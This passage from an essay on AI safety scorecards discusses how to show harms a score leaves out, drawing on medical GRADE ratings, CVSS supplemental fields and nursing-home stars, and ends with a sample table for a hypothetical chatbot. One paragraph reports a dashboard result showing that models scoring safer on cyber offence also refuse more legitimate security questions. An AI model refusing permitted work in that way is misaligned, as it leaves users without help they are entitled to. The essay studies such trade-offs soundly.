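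The study is only weak evidence about readers in general. The researchers used a convenience sample of people who were easy to reach. Even if the 21 participants had been a random sample, the true share of readers who understood what the score left out could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 68%. Participants also rated their own understanding, so some of the 20 who thought they understood the score may have been wrong.

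In a better study, researchers would ask people questions with correct answers, such as whether the score covers emotional dependence. They could randomly assign people to see either the score alone or the score with a note about what it leaves out, then compare the two groups' answers and which chatbot they would choose for a teenager.

### One number or a page of results

When Stein-Perlman announced the new version of AI Lab Watch, some commenters disagreed about its numbers. Anders Lindström called it silly to give percentage scores based on guesswork and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. habryka, who had worked on the site's design, responded to the general complaint by saying that the numbers helped organise the material. Without them, habryka argued, readers would face a huge amount of prose, while a table could direct them to the categories where companies differed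 most.

Even an imprecise score can help readers decide where to look, because someone who notices a gap between 68% and 37% can open both entries and read the evidence. But someone who only sees the totals may think that a lead of one or two percentage points is meaningful. If the makers of a score can't explain what would raise a company from 37% to 50%, they should probably use broad bands and publish the evidence for each.

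A single rating can influence people who would never read a detailed comparison. Medicare's public ratings of nursing homes initially had little effect on consumers' choices. After Medicare condensed them into one to five stars in December 2008, one-star homes lost market share and five-star homes gained it. A similar rating for chatbots might put more pressure on developers than a page of separate results, but it would also push them harder to focus on whatever the rating included.

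News stories about a score can easily leave out its limitations. The AFP story published by NDTV reported Anthropic's C+ and the companies' ranks, but not the institute's warning that its Current Harms grades probably understate harm. It also swapped two of the institute's ranks, listing DeepSeek as fifth and Z.ai as eighth. News stories would be more likely to include a warning if it were part of the rating, for example "C+, user harm not measured".

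If a dashboard shows separate results without a total, readers who don't have time to study 17 benchmarks may count the green cells, which gives them an equally weighted score that nobody has checked. The best compromise is probably to publish a total with a name that covers only what it measures, alongside its components and a list of the most important harms it leaves out.

### Showing a harm without scoring it

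The simplest way to show an unscored harm is a coverage statement, a short note on what a score includes and leaves out. The Future of Life Institute's list of harms missing from its Current Harms domain is a good example, but it appears 12 pages after the table of grades. For System A, a scorecard could print this directly below the score: "85 for refusals, jailbreaks and privacy. Protection from user harm not included." A general warning that no score is perfect would be much less useful, because it wouldn't help a school notice that the component it cares about is missing.

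A scorecard can also rate the certainty of its evidence separately from the result. Medicine has a widely used system for this called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). It rates the evidence for each outcome of a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Evidence from randomised trials normally starts as high, and evidence from observational studies as low. Reviewers lower the rating for five reasons:

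- weaknesses in how researchers ran the studies;
- results that conflict with one another;
- evidence about different people, treatments or outcomes from those in question;
- too little data for a precise estimate;
- signs that researchers left some results unpublished.

Raters can raise the rating of observational evidence if, for instance, the effect is very large. But the rating measures certainty about the effect rather than how well the treatment works, so a small effect can have a high rating and a large effect a low one.

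The same method would suit evidence about chatbots. The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found a link between heavy use and loneliness, but that evidence would start with a rating of low certainty because participants chose how long to talk to the chatbot. A trial of another company's chatbot would receive a lower certainty rating as evidence about System A because it tested a different product. AI Lab Watch instead includes the quality of evidence in its weights.

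Readers might take "low certainty" to mean that harm is unlikely, so "unknown, could be serious" would be a clearer label for a component with wide bounds. GRADE also usually rates the certainty of an overall conclusion no higher than that of the least certain critical outcome. If an AI scorecard followed this rule and treated user harm as critical, nearly every overall safety grade would currently have very low certainty, even if the other tests used many thousands of prompts.

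A scoring system can also record a harm without counting it in the score. Version 4 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, has six supplemental fields that don't affect the score. One records whether an attack could injure people. Others cover factors such as how easily attackers could automate the attack and how well the system would recover. Each organisation can decide how much these fields matter. It can also calculate its own score that counts danger to people, so a hospital could rate a flaw in an infusion pump higher than the published score does.

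EuroSafeAI's dashboard marks some benchmarks as "diagnostic" and displays their results without counting them towards the grade. One of them tests whether models answer legitimate security questions. Anthropic scores 73.3 for cyber offence but 54.6 on this test, while Mistral scores 10.2 and 98.8. Without the ungraded result, readers couldn't see that the safer models also refuse more legitimate requests.

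System A's entry could combine all three formats:

| Component | Result | Certainty | Counts towards the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 90 | High | Yes |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 80 | High | Yes |
| Privacy | 85 | High | Yes |
| Protection from user harm | Between 20 and 80 | Very low | No |

A developer gets no points for improving an unscored field, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument still applies, and effort may go to the three components that count. But the developer also has less reason to manipulate the unscored result. A field is most useful if leaving it blank has a visible consequence, so the scorecard could print "no evidence supplied" in the same size as the grade. That would put some pressure on A's developer to study its users, without requiring the scorecard to invent a result.
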